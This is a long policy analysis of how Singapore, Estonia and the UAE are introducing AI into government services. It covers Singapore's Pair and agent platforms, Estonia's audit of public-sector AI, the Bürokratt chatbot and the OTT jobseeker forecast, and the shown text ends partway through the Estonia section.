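# Small, high-capacity states as early testbeds for government AI

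## What are small, high-capacity states, and why would others watch them?

Singapore, Estonia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are putting artificial intelligence into public services earlier than most governments, and larger countries look to them for lessons. Each is, by at least some definitions, a small state, meaning a country with a small population and administration. Each also has high state capacity, which means its government has the skilled staff, money, data and working institutions to carry out what it decides. Together, these two properties make such countries attractive as testbeds, places where people try a system under real conditions so that others can learn from the result. A tax office that changes how it checks returns can serve as a testbed without planning an experiment, provided that outsiders can see what happened.

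### Smallness and capacity

There is no agreed population limit for a small state. The World Bank's *Small States Update* (2025) gives the Bank's formal limit as 1.5 million people, but the Bank also works with a Small States Forum of 50 countries, ten of them slightly above that limit. The World Bank's (2023) list of forum members includes Estonia but not Singapore or the UAE. All three belong to the Forum of Small States at the United Nations, a separate and much looser group of 108 members that Singapore co-founded in 1992. Guests on the UN group's fellowship programme included the ambassador of Tanzania, a country of more than 60 million people, according to Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Visit to Singapore by Permanent Representatives to the United Nations* (2026).

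Public administration scholars tend to define small states by a low population limit. Randma-Liiv (2002), in *Small States and Bureaucracy*, used 2 million, while noting that economists and political scientists go as high as 20 million. The limit is lower in public administration because administration depends on who knows whom. In a small society, the same people meet repeatedly in different roles, which changes how an office works. Jugl, Veenendaal and colleagues (2024), in *How does population size influence administrative performance?*, set no threshold because any figure would be arbitrary. Treating size as a matter of degree seems better here too, since Estonia has far more of the typical features of a small state than Singapore does.

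Being small does not in itself give a state high capacity. Jugl and colleagues chose three very small countries that otherwise have little in common: Malta, Samoa and Suriname. Their populations range from about 205,000 to 615,000, and their incomes per head differ almost sevenfold. The researchers held 71 interviews, mainly with public officials, and reasoned that a pattern common to all three countries probably came from size. They found that smallness tended to weaken decision-making by legal rule and to make patronage easier, with officials handing out public services as personal or political favours. The study included no large country, so it cannot show whether bigger states do better, but it does show that a small administration is not necessarily a good one.

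Jugl (2022) compared countries of different sizes in *Country Size and Public Administration*, using worldwide indicators and case studies of Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Germany. She suggested that midsize countries may perform best because they are large enough to afford specialists and small enough to avoid the worst coordination problems. If so, something other than size must explain Estonia's reputation.

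### The three countries

Singapore is a city-state of about 6 million people. It is a parliamentary republic with no provincial tier of government, and the People's Action Party has governed it since 1959. Its public service employs roughly 150,000 people across ministries and statutory boards, which are agencies with their own legal identity. Output per head is around US$90,000, among the highest in the world. The Government Technology Agency (GovTech) builds shared systems for the rest of government, and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) oversees the digital economy. In its *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024), IMDA describes itself as an economic developer, regulator and "social leveller", roles that a larger country would often give to separate bodies.

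Estonia has about 1.4 million people and output per head roughly a third of Singapore's. It is a parliamentary republic with coalition governments, and much of its AI and data law comes from the European Union, of which it is a member. State ministries and agencies employ somewhat over 20,000 people, not counting teachers or hospital staff. The Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs sets digital policy, and the Information System Authority runs the shared infrastructure. Estonia is the only one of the three that meets every definition of smallness above.

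The UAE is an awkward fit for the category of small, high-capacity states. Its population of about 11 million is larger than that of Austria, Switzerland or Denmark. It is a federation of seven emirates, each under a hereditary ruler, with an advisory national council and no political parties. About nine in ten residents are not citizens. Output per head is around US$50,000, though oil wealth lies mostly in Abu Dhabi. The Telecommunications and Digital Government Regulatory Authority handles federal digital services, while Abu Dhabi and Dubai have their own digital departments, so a single head count of public servants would mean little.

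The UAE still belongs in the comparison, partly because a small society can exist inside a larger state. Randma-Liiv takes this point from the anthropologist Burton Benedict, who distinguished the size of a state from the size of a society. Emirati citizens, who fill the senior posts, number little more than a million, close to the population of Estonia. Dubai, with about 4 million residents and its own government, also resembles a city-state more than a province.

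### The case for watching them

Much of the argument for watching small states is that they can act quickly. The Portulans Institute argues in *Small States, Big Signals* (2026) that they have fewer veto points (bodies that must consent to a reform) than large federations. A ministry that wants to change how it handles applications may have to persuade two or three other agencies instead of fifty regional governments. Ministers are also closer to the work of their departments. In Luxembourg, according to forum.lu's *How size matters*, they know local problems first-hand and take part in their departments' daily business to a degree that would be hard to imagine in a large state.

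Small states also get feedback on new services quickly, and the Portulans Institute describes two mechanisms. First, a new service reaches most of a small population sooner, so evidence from real use builds up early and faults come to light. Second, reports from front-line staff pass through fewer layers before they reach somebody who can change the design. The second mechanism is more persuasive, because some faults are too rare to show up in a small population.

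Estonia and Singapore also already have working digital systems. Estonian residents have a secure digital identity, and the institute reports that by late 2024 they could complete every state service online. Its Network Readiness Index, which compares countries on technology, skills, governance and impact, ranks Singapore third and Estonia thirteenth. The institute warns that such rankings can overrate small economies, because many indicators are measured per person or relative to national income. It adds that small size speeds up coordination only where the administration is already capable.

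Small states also have a stronger motive to adopt software that does part of a scarce specialist's job. Randma-Liiv observes that a small state needs most of the same kinds of specialist as a large one but cannot spread their cost over many cases. An agency may have to employ an archivist for only a few hours' work a week. But the software also costs more per resident in a small state. A system that costs €10 million to build comes to about €7 per resident in Estonia and 12 cents in Germany. Small states therefore gain most from tools that they can share between agencies or adopt from elsewhere.

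Peter Katzenstein's *Small States in World Markets* (1985) suggests why such countries might move first. The book compared seven small European states with five large industrial ones and found that the small ones opened their economies further, compensated their citizens more generously and adapted more flexibly. In *Small States and Small States Revisited* (2003), Katzenstein stressed that the main cause was a shared perception of vulnerability rather than size itself. Employers, unions and parties that felt exposed to the outside world came to regard one another as partners, coordinated informally across policy areas and learned quickly from their mistakes.

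Katzenstein's argument may not extend to Estonia, which suffered a state-linked cyberattack in 2007, or to Singapore. He studied countries that had entered world markets early, and left out the small states of East and Southeast Asia and of socialist eastern Europe. The partnership he described also depended on organised labour and on bargaining between political parties. The UAE permits neither unions nor parties, so if a sense of vulnerability drives its reforms, it must do so in some other way. Kattel (2012), in *Small States, Innovation and Techno-Economic Paradigms*, cites Venice, Florence and Delft as earlier examples of small places that out-innovated much larger rivals. These examples count against the idea that innovation needs scale, although their innovations were commercial rather than administrative.

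A 2026 UN Development Programme (UNDP) publication, also titled *Small States, Big Signals*, argues instead that small states run into AI's practical limits first because they have little slack, so problems surface faster and are harder to absorb. It draws on work in eleven countries and territories, including Trinidad and Tobago, where officials concluded that they could set terms for AI vendors through purchasing contracts without waiting for legislation. On this view, a government's constraints make it informative, which is in tension with choosing rich, capable states as models. Singapore can pay to fix a fault that would end a project elsewhere, and observers may never learn of the fault.

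### What smallness costs

Closeness also has drawbacks. Sarapuu (2010), in *Comparative Analysis of State Administrations*, identified five traits of smaller administrations in the literature: a limited scope of activity, officials with several functions, reliance on informal structures, weak steering and control, and a strong role for personalities. Randma-Liiv describes how these work in practice. Managers shape jobs around the people they have, and a unit can flourish or collapse when one person moves. Specialists have few colleagues to learn from. Where a country has only one or two experts in a field, nobody local is qualified to judge their work, and a superior who gives someone a bad assessment will keep meeting that person at work and socially for years.

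In a small state, the official who buys an AI system may also write the rules for its use and report on whether it succeeded. Informal communication makes trials harder to follow from abroad, because decisions made in conversation often leave no record of the reasons. Outsiders may therefore learn very little from a trial, even when the state running it learns a great deal. *Public administration and crisis governance in small states* (Sarapuu and Jugl, 2024) gives the example of Palau, a Pacific island state, where close personal and family ties among leaders probably helped them coordinate during the COVID-19 pandemic but made it hard to follow why policy suddenly changed.

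In more recent work, researchers judge the same traits more favourably. During the pandemic, the Faroe Islands quickly built up testing capacity by adapting facilities that had tested salmon for a virus. Sarapuu and Jugl use this case to show how improvisation can make up for thin preparation. Randma-Liiv and Sarapuu (2025), in *Small states as poster children of robust governance?*, argue that small states have long lived with the kind of turbulence that large ones now regard as new, and that officials with several roles and strong networks help them cope. But improvisation suits an emergency better than it suits a system that must treat thousands of applicants alike for years. Sarapuu and Jugl also caution that crisis solutions may not last once the next problem draws away staff and money.

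Most of the research concerns islands and states of under 2 million people, so its warnings apply more to Estonia than to Singapore, whose public service is large enough for staff to specialise. The UAE eases its staff shortage by hiring abroad, a remedy Randma-Liiv also discusses, but this makes it dependent on people who may leave.

All three depend on outside suppliers. *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), published by RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, quotes a developer in the region who asked what would happen if Western powers decided "to turn their models off". Singapore has responded by hosting both American and Chinese technology firms while spending over S$1 billion on its own AI capacity.

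Small states report similar constraints. For the AI playbook, which IMDA compiled with Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, Singapore asked members of the Forum of Small States what held them back. Their answers concerned funding, small domestic markets, access to data, and expertise. Estonia's economics ministry wrote that small states often lack high-performance computing and cutting-edge research, and recommended open-source tools that others can reuse. The playbook also describes what member governments are doing about training, infrastructure and regulation. It is valuable as a record of what these governments think they lack, but it is weaker evidence that their remedies work because it relies largely on their own descriptions.

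### The terms of the debate

Suppose a parent applies for a childcare subsidy. A chatbot can explain the rules, while an AI agent can carry out multi-step tasks in other software. It might look up the family's income, complete the form and send it to an official for a decision. The government first has to know that the person online is the parent. A digital identity is a state-backed way to prove this and, often, to sign documents. The income and birth records are probably in different databases. A data exchange layer, such as Estonia's X-Road, is a set of shared rules and software that lets those databases query one another securely without being merged.

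Before relying on the agent, the government might try it in a regulatory or technical sandbox. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator supervises a trial and advises on the rules or relaxes them for a limited time, perhaps letting software make a decision that the law reserves for an official. A technical sandbox is a controlled trial of how the system behaves and changes no law. Testers might, for instance, run the system on invented families whose correct entitlement they already know. Assurance is the broader work of testing, documentation and outside checks meant to show that an AI system does what its makers claim, within stated risks.

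If a second country then copies the agent, or the law or agency behind it, this is called policy transfer. Whether the agent will perform as well there is a question of external validity, the extent to which a result found in one place holds in another. Randma-Liiv doubted that small states could safely copy large ones, but added that nobody had yet shown transfer to be harder between countries of different sizes than between countries of similar size.

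The stage a system has reached also matters. A system in use handles real cases routinely. A piloted system is on limited trial, with a restricted group of users or for a fixed period. An announced system has only been promised. Estonia's aim of having its entire public sector deploy AI by 2030, which appears in the playbook, is still an announcement, however capable its government. A pilot can show that staff and residents can work with a system for a few months, usually with its designers close at hand. Only routine use exposes it to staff turnover, budget cuts and unusual cases that nobody thought to include in the trial.

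## How is Singapore putting AI into its public service?

Singapore gave its officials generative AI, which produces text and other content, before offering comparable assistants to the public. It started with tools that write and summarise, then added tools that carry out tasks. By early December 2026, most of its roughly 150,000 public officers had used AI at work, and officers had built thousands of chatbots. Some groups of staff also had AI agents, but GovTech had not announced the launch of the platform it plans to use to give all staff access to them. For residents, the main new service was a chatbot in public testing that explains government schemes but does not make decisions.

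### From assistants to agents

The first widely available tool was Pair, a chatbot that officers use to draft, summarise, research and write code. Open Government Products, a GovTech division that works independently, launched it in 2023, and The Straits Times described it in 2025 as a secure version of ChatGPT. Officers use Pair on government-issued devices and may enter data classified as "Restricted" or "Sensitive", which GovTech advertises as an advantage.

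Pair gained over 11,000 users in the first two months of its trial. In October 2024 it had 55,000 users in 148 agencies, half of them active, according to GovInsider's *Government's role important to ensure use of AI for public good*. By May 2025 the government reported about 100,000 users. Figures for regular use in 2026 differ. GovTech says more than half of all public officers use Pair regularly, according to The Star's *Singapore to create a registry of AI agents for 150,000 public officers*, while GovInsider's *An infrastructure-first approach as key to scaling public sector AI* gives a third of civil servants. These figures could both be correct, because the civil service is only part of the wider public service and neither article defines regular use.

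Officers were next able to build assistants themselves with AIBots, a GovTech tool for setting up chatbots that answer from an agency's own documents. When somebody asks a question, the software finds relevant passages and passes them to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Officers have used these chatbots to answer personnel queries and to guide colleagues through budgeting and procurement.

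GovTech's *Public Sector Transformation Awards 2026* (2026) reports that more than 22,000 officers in over 130 agencies have built their own tools. This figure combines AIBots with OwnselfGather, a separate product for building case management systems, so the number who have built an AI assistant is probably smaller. It also counts everyone who has built a tool, so it would include an officer who made a chatbot in ten minutes and then forgot about it.

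Singapore has introduced AI agents to its officials one group at a time. In August 2025, GovTech announced that selected officers would get Google Agentspace, a platform for building and managing agents (GovInsider, *Singapore government first in Asia to deploy agentic AI*). In March 2026, Jasmin Lau, the minister in charge of GovTech, told Parliament that the agency was piloting coding agents (*Speech by MOS Jasmin Lau at the Committee of Supply Debate 2026*). By May, engineers could use approved commercial products such as GitHub Copilot and Claude Code, depending on their role and the sensitivity of the code (GovTech, *Building better, faster*, 2026).

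Public healthcare has moved faster. Synapxe, the national health technology agency, introduced a platform called Agentsea in June 2026. Staff have since built more than 12,000 agents on it, according to GovInsider's *Singapore's public healthcare workers can now build their own AI agents*, for tasks such as summarising clinical records and drawing up rosters. As with AIBots, this figure does not show how many agents are in regular use.

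GovTech is developing AI Assistant Desk (Desk), which it describes as a secure personal digital assistant for every government employee. Some officers were testing it in June 2026, and GovTech planned a wider roll-out later in the year, according to GovInsider's *Singapore gears up to scale public sector's use of AI agents*. On its tenth-anniversary web page, GovTech describes the platform as "being developed", and the announcements on its *Media* page from mid-October to 5 November include no launch of Desk. On this evidence, Desk is a pilot, and the 150,000 officers are the users GovTech hopes to reach.

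### How GovTech governs the tools

Much of GovTech's control comes from supplying the tools itself. Agencies choose from a searchable catalogue of central products, which GovTech opened in 2026 because officers often did not know where to start (GovInsider, *GovTech Singapore's platform helps agencies find the right tools*). They can also combine products. In 2025, the Health Sciences Authority built a vaping enforcement system from shared components in three weeks. Lau estimated that building it from scratch would have taken months.

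Shared platforms also make rules easier to apply, because a restriction that GovTech builds into one covers every agency that uses it. GovInsider contrasts this with the US federal government, where agencies reported 3,611 separate AI uses in 2025 and each applies central policy according to its own capacity. But a fault in a shared platform can affect many agencies at once.

Before an AI application goes live, its developers can test it with Litmus, a GovTech product that simulates hostile use to find safety and security weaknesses. Once the application is running, a companion product, Sentinel, screens the text passing through it. About a third of government agencies use the two products daily, according to GovTech's *AI Applications in Government* (2024). GovTech also wrote its own language filter, LionGuard 2, instead of buying one, because filters designed for Western users often miss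 abuse in Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English) or in sentences that switch between languages.

Desk adds controls specific to agents. Suppose an officer sets up an agent that summarises complaints each week and emails the summary to her team. A registry would record that she owns the agent and what it does. Rules in the platform could stop the agent from deleting the complaint files or emailing anyone outside government, and could limit how many people it emails. An automated check would look for offensive language in her instructions and the agent's output. The rules would stay in place even if GovTech replaced the underlying tool with another vendor's. GovTech's chief executive, Goh Wei Boon, gave the blocked actions as examples of what the rules could include, so the final list may differ.

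These controls deal mainly with security and accountability. They would not catch a summary that miscounted the complaints, since it would contain nothing offensive and go to permitted recipients. The registry would help an investigator find the agent's owner, but only after somebody noticed the mistake. It is also unclear whether the registry will cover agents that staff build elsewhere, such as the thousands on Agentsea.

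The government is still deciding how to supervise the thousands of agents already at work, or at least available, and ministers have been fairly open about how much remains unsettled. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, said in July 2026 that the risks of agents were "honestly not completely well understood" (Young, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*, 2026). In October the government was still running trials and revising its frameworks (CNA, *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*, 2026). A month later Lau, answering a motion on national digital identity, told Parliament that Singapore was working with industry and other regulators on safeguards and standards (AsiaOne, *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026).

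### Foreign models under local control

Singapore relies largely on foreign language models for these tools, and tries to limit the downsides of that dependence. GovTech built Pair on Claude Sonnet 4, from the American company Anthropic. GovInsider reported in *Is it time to say goodbye to 'Ask Jamie'?* that the government's public chatbots have used models from Google, and OpenAI models supplied through Microsoft.

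GovTech keeps the product separate from the model that produces its text. It runs the part that officers see and sets the rules on access and data, so it can switch to a better or cheaper model without rebuilding the product. It may already have switched models with Pair, if The Straits Times was right to call the earlier version a form of ChatGPT, an OpenAI product.

The government also wants to keep its data away from suppliers. According to GovTech, everything officers enter into Pair stays within government infrastructure, and outside cloud companies do not log it. For more sensitive work, GovTech and two security and technology agencies can use Google's Gemini models on servers that are housed in local data centres and have no connection to the public internet. Officers at these agencies can build agents without sending data abroad.

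GovInsider's term for this, "sovereign" AI, seems generous. Singapore controls the data and chooses the supplier, but the suppliers still decide which models exist, what they cost and who may have them. Being able to switch suppliers protects Singapore if one company raises its prices or falls behind. It would help much less if the US government restricted exports of all American models. RSIS recorded a similar fear among developers in the region. Gemini on disconnected servers should be harder to withdraw at short notice, but Singapore would still need Google for newer versions.

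Swapping models also takes work, because two models can respond differently to the same instructions. A chatbot that answered procurement questions well on one model may need retesting on another. AIBots has thousands of chatbots, so officers with no engineering background would have to do much of that testing.

### Services for the public

Singapore has been slower to offer generative AI to residents. Its government-wide chatbot, Chat.Gov.SG, was in public testing by August 2026. ServiceSG, GovTech and the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) developed it with OpenAI, according to the Public Service Division's *Transforming how we work as One Public Service*. Residents describe their situation in everyday language, and the chatbot summarises relevant information from official websites and points them to the next step.

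The chatbot does not assess eligibility, make decisions or submit applications, and SupportGoWhere's *About Chat.Gov.SG (Beta)* tells users not to enter personal or sensitive information. The parent seeking a childcare subsidy could learn that the scheme exists but would still have to apply through the responsible agency. GovTech and the Public Service Division stress that the chatbot does not replace helplines or officers, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026).

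Britain, a much larger country, launched a similar chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, in its government mobile app in May 2026, ahead of Singapore (Government Digital Service, 2026). Singapore's delay fits its policy of trying tools on officials, where mistakes usually do less harm, before offering them to residents. GovInsider cites the French government's chatbot, Albert, as a warning. France piloted Albert in its public service centres while its answers were still unreliable, and later decided against extending it in its original form.

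The most ambitious public uses would involve AI agents. In August 2025 the government was experimenting with agents that could help people through business licence applications involving several agencies, and help social workers with the paperwork for aid (Boo, 2025, *S'pore to test AI agents for delivery of public services*). Both are harder tests than a chatbot, because an error could delay a business opening or leave a family without money. The government does not appear to have published results from either experiment, and neither seems to have become a routine service.

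Older and simpler systems handle far more cases. Since 2021, residents have used the OneService chatbot on WhatsApp and Telegram to report problems such as litter or broken facilities. The chatbot extracts the details, predicts the category and sends the report to an agency. It handles over 30,000 cases a month. The national jobs portal uses ten AI models to match people with vacancies.

Several other services are at an earlier stage:

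- The Senior Support Recommender asks older people and their carers a few questions and suggests schemes from a portal that lists nearly 300. Lau said in March 2026 that her colleagues were still refining it.
- Polyglot translates government web pages into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Koh (2026), in *New pilot trials AI translations of online govt resources*, reported the start of its pilot in June.
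- Mark.ly helps teachers mark handwritten work in 18 schools, and about 300 students are trying LangBuddy, a chatbot for practising their mother tongue.
- A drawing app looks for early signs of dementia in a trial with 1,000 older people, with no medical professional present.

Residents may also get clearer information about the chatbots they use. In July 2026 IMDA published voluntary guidelines asking chatbot providers for a plain-language "info card" that covers a product's limits, safety practices and use of data. The National Library Board and the Health Promotion Board plan to refer to the guidelines for their own chatbots, according to Xinhua's *Singapore encourages AI chatbot providers to display plain-language "info cards"* (2026).

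### How much time does it save?

Almost every published figure on benefits comes from the government. Lau reported that Scribe, which transcribes social workers' conversations and drafts their case notes, saves an average of 36 minutes of documentation per conversation. More than 100 social service agencies and all public healthcare institutions use it. In government call centres, automatic transcription cut the time for documenting a case by 72%, or about 99 seconds a call, according to GovTech's *Annual Report 2024/2025*, which implies a fall from roughly 137 seconds to 38. GovTech also credits the OneService chatbot with saving about 2,000 working hours, or four minutes a case if that figure is monthly.

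These savings are plausible, particularly for Scribe, because writing up a long and emotional conversation takes time. But GovTech and Lau give these figures without explaining how they measured the savings or how much time staff spent correcting errors. Social workers rewrote the notes from an early version of Scribe because the notes were badly organised, so counting only the minutes saved on typing would have overstated the benefit. The team then let users choose the topics and writing style.

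The figures also do not show whether residents are better off. Writing case notes faster gives a social worker more time, but the benefit depends on how she uses it. GovTech has claimed that call-centre agents could handle 40% more calls, but this measures the volume of work, and callers might care more about whether they got the right answer.

No independent evaluation of Pair, AIBots or Desk appears to be public. The closest to an outside study is Miller (2025), *Lessons Learned from Sandboxing, Piloting and Policy Experimentation with AI*, which the United Nations commissioned. Steven Miller, an emeritus professor at Singapore Management University, interviewed ten people about digital projects in nine settings. One was a GovTech official who discussed Singapore's use of AI. Miller concluded that developers can test a model on old data fairly quickly, but that trials with real users take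 much longer, sometimes years when a system supports important decisions. The interviews explain how practitioners work, but they cannot show how well Singapore's tools perform, because Miller relied on people involved in such projects and did not measure results.

### The restructuring of GovTech

A government needs skilled people of its own to build shared platforms, test models and switch between suppliers. GovTech has grown from 1,800 employees in 2016 to about 3,900, and it posts around 1,600 engineers to other agencies. Few governments of any size have a comparable central team, but in July 2026 GovTech decided that it had too many people with the wrong skills.

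GovTech had traditionally delivered projects one at a time, often by managing outside vendors. It now wants permanent teams that build, run and keep improving a product. This requires more software engineers, designers, product managers and security specialists, and fewer people who oversee contracts. MDDI (2026) told Parliament that GovTech had tried to make the change through recruitment, retraining and normal turnover, but that this had been too slow.

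GovTech plans to carry out the restructuring in three phases over two years. The first phase affected 305 officers. Of these, 102 kept a role or moved to one that needed their existing skills, 110 entered apprenticeships or other retraining on full pay, and 93 lost their jobs. According to AsiaOne's *GovTech shake-up to affect up to 9% of workforce* (2026), GovTech said neither AI nor cost-cutting was driving the restructuring. It expects its total workforce to grow.

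The eventual scale is unclear. GovTech expects the whole exercise to affect 7 to 9% of its staff, which Marketing-Interactive reports as a share of about 3,900 permanent and contract employees. That would be roughly 270 to 350 people, but the first phase alone involved 305. Either the later phases will be very small, or the percentage refers only to officers who will eventually leave.

Singapore accepted a public dispute over job losses to gain more in-house capacity, which is good evidence that it takes that capacity seriously. The episode also shows that the capacity is less complete than Singapore's reputation suggests. GovTech's chairman, Chng Kai Fong, told staff that each year of delay would leave critical systems older. Lau had made a similar point in March, when she called many early government systems inflexible, expensive and difficult to connect. An agent that has to look up a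 family's income in such a system will be slow or unreliable, even if it runs on a good model.

It is too early to know whether the restructuring will work. MDDI, which approved the plan, will itself judge it by the support given to officers, the skills GovTech gains and the quality of its digital services. At GovTech's tenth anniversary dinner in November 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong acknowledged a difficult period for some officers and said that the agency must keep renewing its capabilities, according to AsiaOne's *GovTech must keep renewing capabilities* (2026). CNA's *GovTech must keep renewing capabilities, will continue to support retrenched officers* (2026) reported that he also wanted policymakers and technologists to work together much earlier. The prime minister thus saw a gap between the people who write policy and those who build the systems for it, even in a city-state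 with one tier of government.

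## How much of Estonia's government AI is in use?

Estonia has an independent count of how much AI its government uses, which Singapore appears to lack. In May 2025 the National Audit Office, which reports to parliament, published a survey of public bodies that put the number of AI systems in active use below 30. The government's own list had more than 130. Since then, the state's shared chatbot has spread to more agencies, and the unemployment fund now relies more on a forecasting tool. Most of the newer plans, including those for AI agents, are still announcements or early trials.

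### What the auditors counted

Of the 48 Estonian state bodies that answered a National Audit Office questionnaire, 20 had built AI systems, according to the office's *Overview of the development of AI solutions in public sector organisations* (2025). The office sent the questionnaire to 58 ministries, agencies and other state bodies. It also interviewed officials and read the government's AI strategies, and finished this work in December 2024. The Tax and Customs Board had models that picked out suspicious VAT refund claims. The farm subsidy agency used satellite data to check whether fields had been mown, and parliament transcribed its sittings with speech recognition.

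The total is uncertain. The auditors wrote in the main text that fewer than 30 systems were in active use, but in the summary that the bodies had created about 30 and were still testing most of them. If the summary is right, the number in routine use is well below 30. But the survey may have missed some systems, because ten bodies did not reply and no local governments were among the respondents.

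The Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs has the longer list, which covers 53 organisations. Its entries are called *kratts*, after a creature in Estonian folklore. Nobody had updated the list for two or three years, and it still included systems that agencies had abandoned. Several specialists also told the auditors that some entries were not AI because they followed fixed rules and could not learn from data. That test is stricter than the one in the EU's AI Act, which does not require a system to adapt after release. The abandoned systems are a bigger problem for anyone using the list to find out which systems Estonia is using. A month before the audit came out, DefenseScoop (2025), an American defence technology site, reported "hundreds of AI use cases" in Estonian agencies in an article about remarks by the country's ambassador.

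Of the 20 bodies that had built AI, 95% said that it reduced the burden on staff and 80% that it improved decisions, but only 45% mentioned cost savings. The auditors concluded that most systems did not yet bring significant savings, better services or faster decisions. Few of the bodies had strong evidence for or against these benefits. Eighteen collected feedback from users and 17 had a person check the results, but only six used independent testing and four held regular audits.

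Officials also used AI that their employers had not built. Of the 48 bodies, 41 used foreign products and 35 had used ChatGPT at some point, but 33 had no internal rules on using such tools safely. A count of home-built systems therefore understates how much AI Estonian officials use. Much of their other AI use lacked the central controls that GovTech places around Pair in Singapore.

### Why there was not more

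Poor data was the most common obstacle, named by 80% of the bodies that had built AI. Of all 48 respondents, 38 rated their data as satisfactory or poor, and a third did nothing to assess or improve it. In the health system, for example, doctors enter much of a patient's information as free text, which is hard for software to analyse.

Even in a country famous for its databases, records can be good enough for an official looking up one person but too inconsistent for training a model on thousands of people. X-Road transfers records between agencies but does not correct them.

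The auditors also found too few people who could build an AI system or even specify what to order, a shortage of specialists that Randma-Liiv described in small states generally. Staff who knew the daily work best rarely suggested uses for AI because they did not know what it could do. The government aimed to train 500 public managers and employees a year, or about one in forty of those in ministries and agencies.

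Half of the builders named legal restrictions as an obstacle, mostly restrictions on personal data. An agency needs a legal basis to use such data, whether to train a model or to apply one. For instance, a hospital may use a patient's records once treatment has begun, but it needs a separate legal basis to feed them into an AI system. The auditors thought uncertainty was part of the problem, since agencies that did not know the rules well tended to give up. They recommended guidance, training and advice, which would be quicker to provide than new legislation.

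Funding was the second most common obstacle, after data, and was named by 65% of the builders. Seven bodies said they had never begun developing planned systems because they lacked money and expertise. Estonia planned to spend €60 million on AI from 2024 to 2026, but only €12 million of it directly on creating systems. That is about €4 million a year, when public authorities' total IT spending had reached €257 million, according to the National Audit Office of Estonia's *IT expenditure and investments by public authorities have doubled in six years* (2025). EU grants pay for much of the development but usually not for maintenance, so an agency can win a grant to build a model and later have no budget to update it. This helps to explain the abandoned systems on the ministry's list.

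Estonia also had no equivalent of GovTech's shared AI platforms. The government was due to produce a plan for common AI infrastructure by September 2023, postponed it by a year, and still had no plan when the auditors finished. In a 2026 grant application, the University of Tartu's computing centre, TÜ HPC keskus, wrote that every agency still had to set up and maintain its own AI software, from document search to user log-in. The centre had a reason to stress the problem because it was asking for money to solve it, but its account fits what the auditors found.

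### Bürokratt, the shared assistant

The home-built system that agencies used most was Bürokratt, a chatbot that the Information System Authority develops and that any public body can put on its website. The government published its vision for Bürokratt in February 2020, according to *Burokratt* (2025), an entry in the policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). ComplexDiscovery's *Extract from Artificial Intelligence for Estonia* describes a plan much broader than a chatbot, with a network of assistants that would let people deal with the state by voice, from any device. The nickname in the title of GovInsider's *Estonia eyes cross-border interoperability for Bürokratt, its ‘Siri of public services’* refers to Apple's voice assistant.

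The network is meant to spare people from working out which agency they need. Suppose a man renewing his passport on the police website asks the chatbot there about a tax refund. In the planned design, a program called a global classifier identifies the responsible agency and passes the question to that agency's chatbot. The tax board's chatbot then answers from the board's own material, much as AIBots does in Singapore, and the man gets his reply without leaving the police website.

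It is unclear how much of this routing works. In September 2025 the authority was still developing the parts that connect the chatbots, according to *Läbipaistvad ja privaatsed TI-assistendid riigisüsteemides*, slides by its head of AI, Liutkevičius (2025). By then it had found a way to anonymise questions. The OECD entry, updated in November 2026, presents automatic routing as a feature of Bürokratt but gives no figures on how often a question changes agency or reaches the right one. The separate chatbots are clearly in use, but there is much less evidence for the network connecting them, which was the original aim.

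By the time of the audit, Bürokratt had cost more than €6 million and ten public bodies used it. That is over €600,000 per body, or a little more than €4 per resident. The cost per body falls as more join. Apolitical reports that Estonia's chief data officer put the number of organisations using it at 18 in October 2025, and the OECD gives a figure of 22 "public-sector service environments" for March 2026. An agency could have more than one such environment, so the number of agencies may not have doubled since the audit.

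The quality of Bürokratt's older version depended heavily on how much work each agency put into training it. The newer version uses a language model and draws its answers from the agency's existing material, which Apolitical reports is already reducing maintenance. The authority introduced it first on id.ee, its website about electronic identity, and by September 2025 more than ten other agencies were testing it.

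Liutkevičius wrote that restricting the chatbot to an agency's own data avoids hallucinations, which are answers that a model makes up. This is too optimistic, because a model can still misread a correct document or combine two rules that do not belong together. He also set out four levels of assistant:

1. a chatbot for a single agency;
2. an assistant for a whole field of policy;
3. an assistant that helps to provide an agency's services without handling sensitive data;
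4. a personal assistant that explains procedures, helps with forms and reminds people of deadlines.

More than five years after the vision paper, Bürokratt was still at the first level. The OECD entry, which Estonia's own contact point submitted, attributes the slow progress to high security and reliability standards. It also mentions positive effects in most places that use Bürokratt but gives no numbers. The team tracks how many questions get correct answers, and publishing that figure would help outsiders more than another count of agencies.

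In November 2026 the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs rated popular AI applications and put Bürokratt on its "yellow list" of tools to use with caution, according to *Министерство предостерегло от использования трех ИИ-приложений. Bürokratt получил желтую отметку* (2026), an article in the Russian-language business newspaper Деловые ведомости. ChatGPT and Claude received the same rating, so Bürokratt was hardly singled out. But the state had spent years and millions of euros on an assistant that was supposed to set an example in trustworthiness, and its own digital ministry did not rate it above those two commercial products.

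### OTT, a forecast for jobseekers

OTT, a tool at the Estonian Unemployment Insurance Fund, is a clearer case of AI in routine use. Counsellors had between 220 and 320 clients each, according to slides from the OECD (2021), and needed to know quickly who would find work without help. They used to rely on experience and about 45 indicators assessed by hand.

The fund built OTT with the University of Tartu and the software company Nortal, and counsellors began using it in October 2020. OTT is a random forest, a model that combines the forecasts of many decision trees. Each tree makes its forecast by working through a series of questions about the person, perhaps about their last job or where they live. The developers trained the model on five years of unemployment records, and it uses 60 attributes of each client. The counsellor sees the client's chance of finding work within six months, the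 chance of becoming unemployed again and the ten factors that matter most.

Estonia's Chancellor of Justice, an independent official who checks whether public bodies respect people's rights, observed the use of OTT in late 2024. She and her advisers watched ten staff members advise 18 people at two offices, according to her letter to the fund, *Prognoosimudeli OTT kasutamine Eesti Töötukassa töös* (Õiguskantsler, 2025). They found no breach of rights and no sign of discrimination, though 18 meetings are too few to reveal a bias that affects a small group. The chancellor asked the fund to tell jobseekers more clearly that it uses AI to profile them, and stressed that a counsellor always made the final decision.

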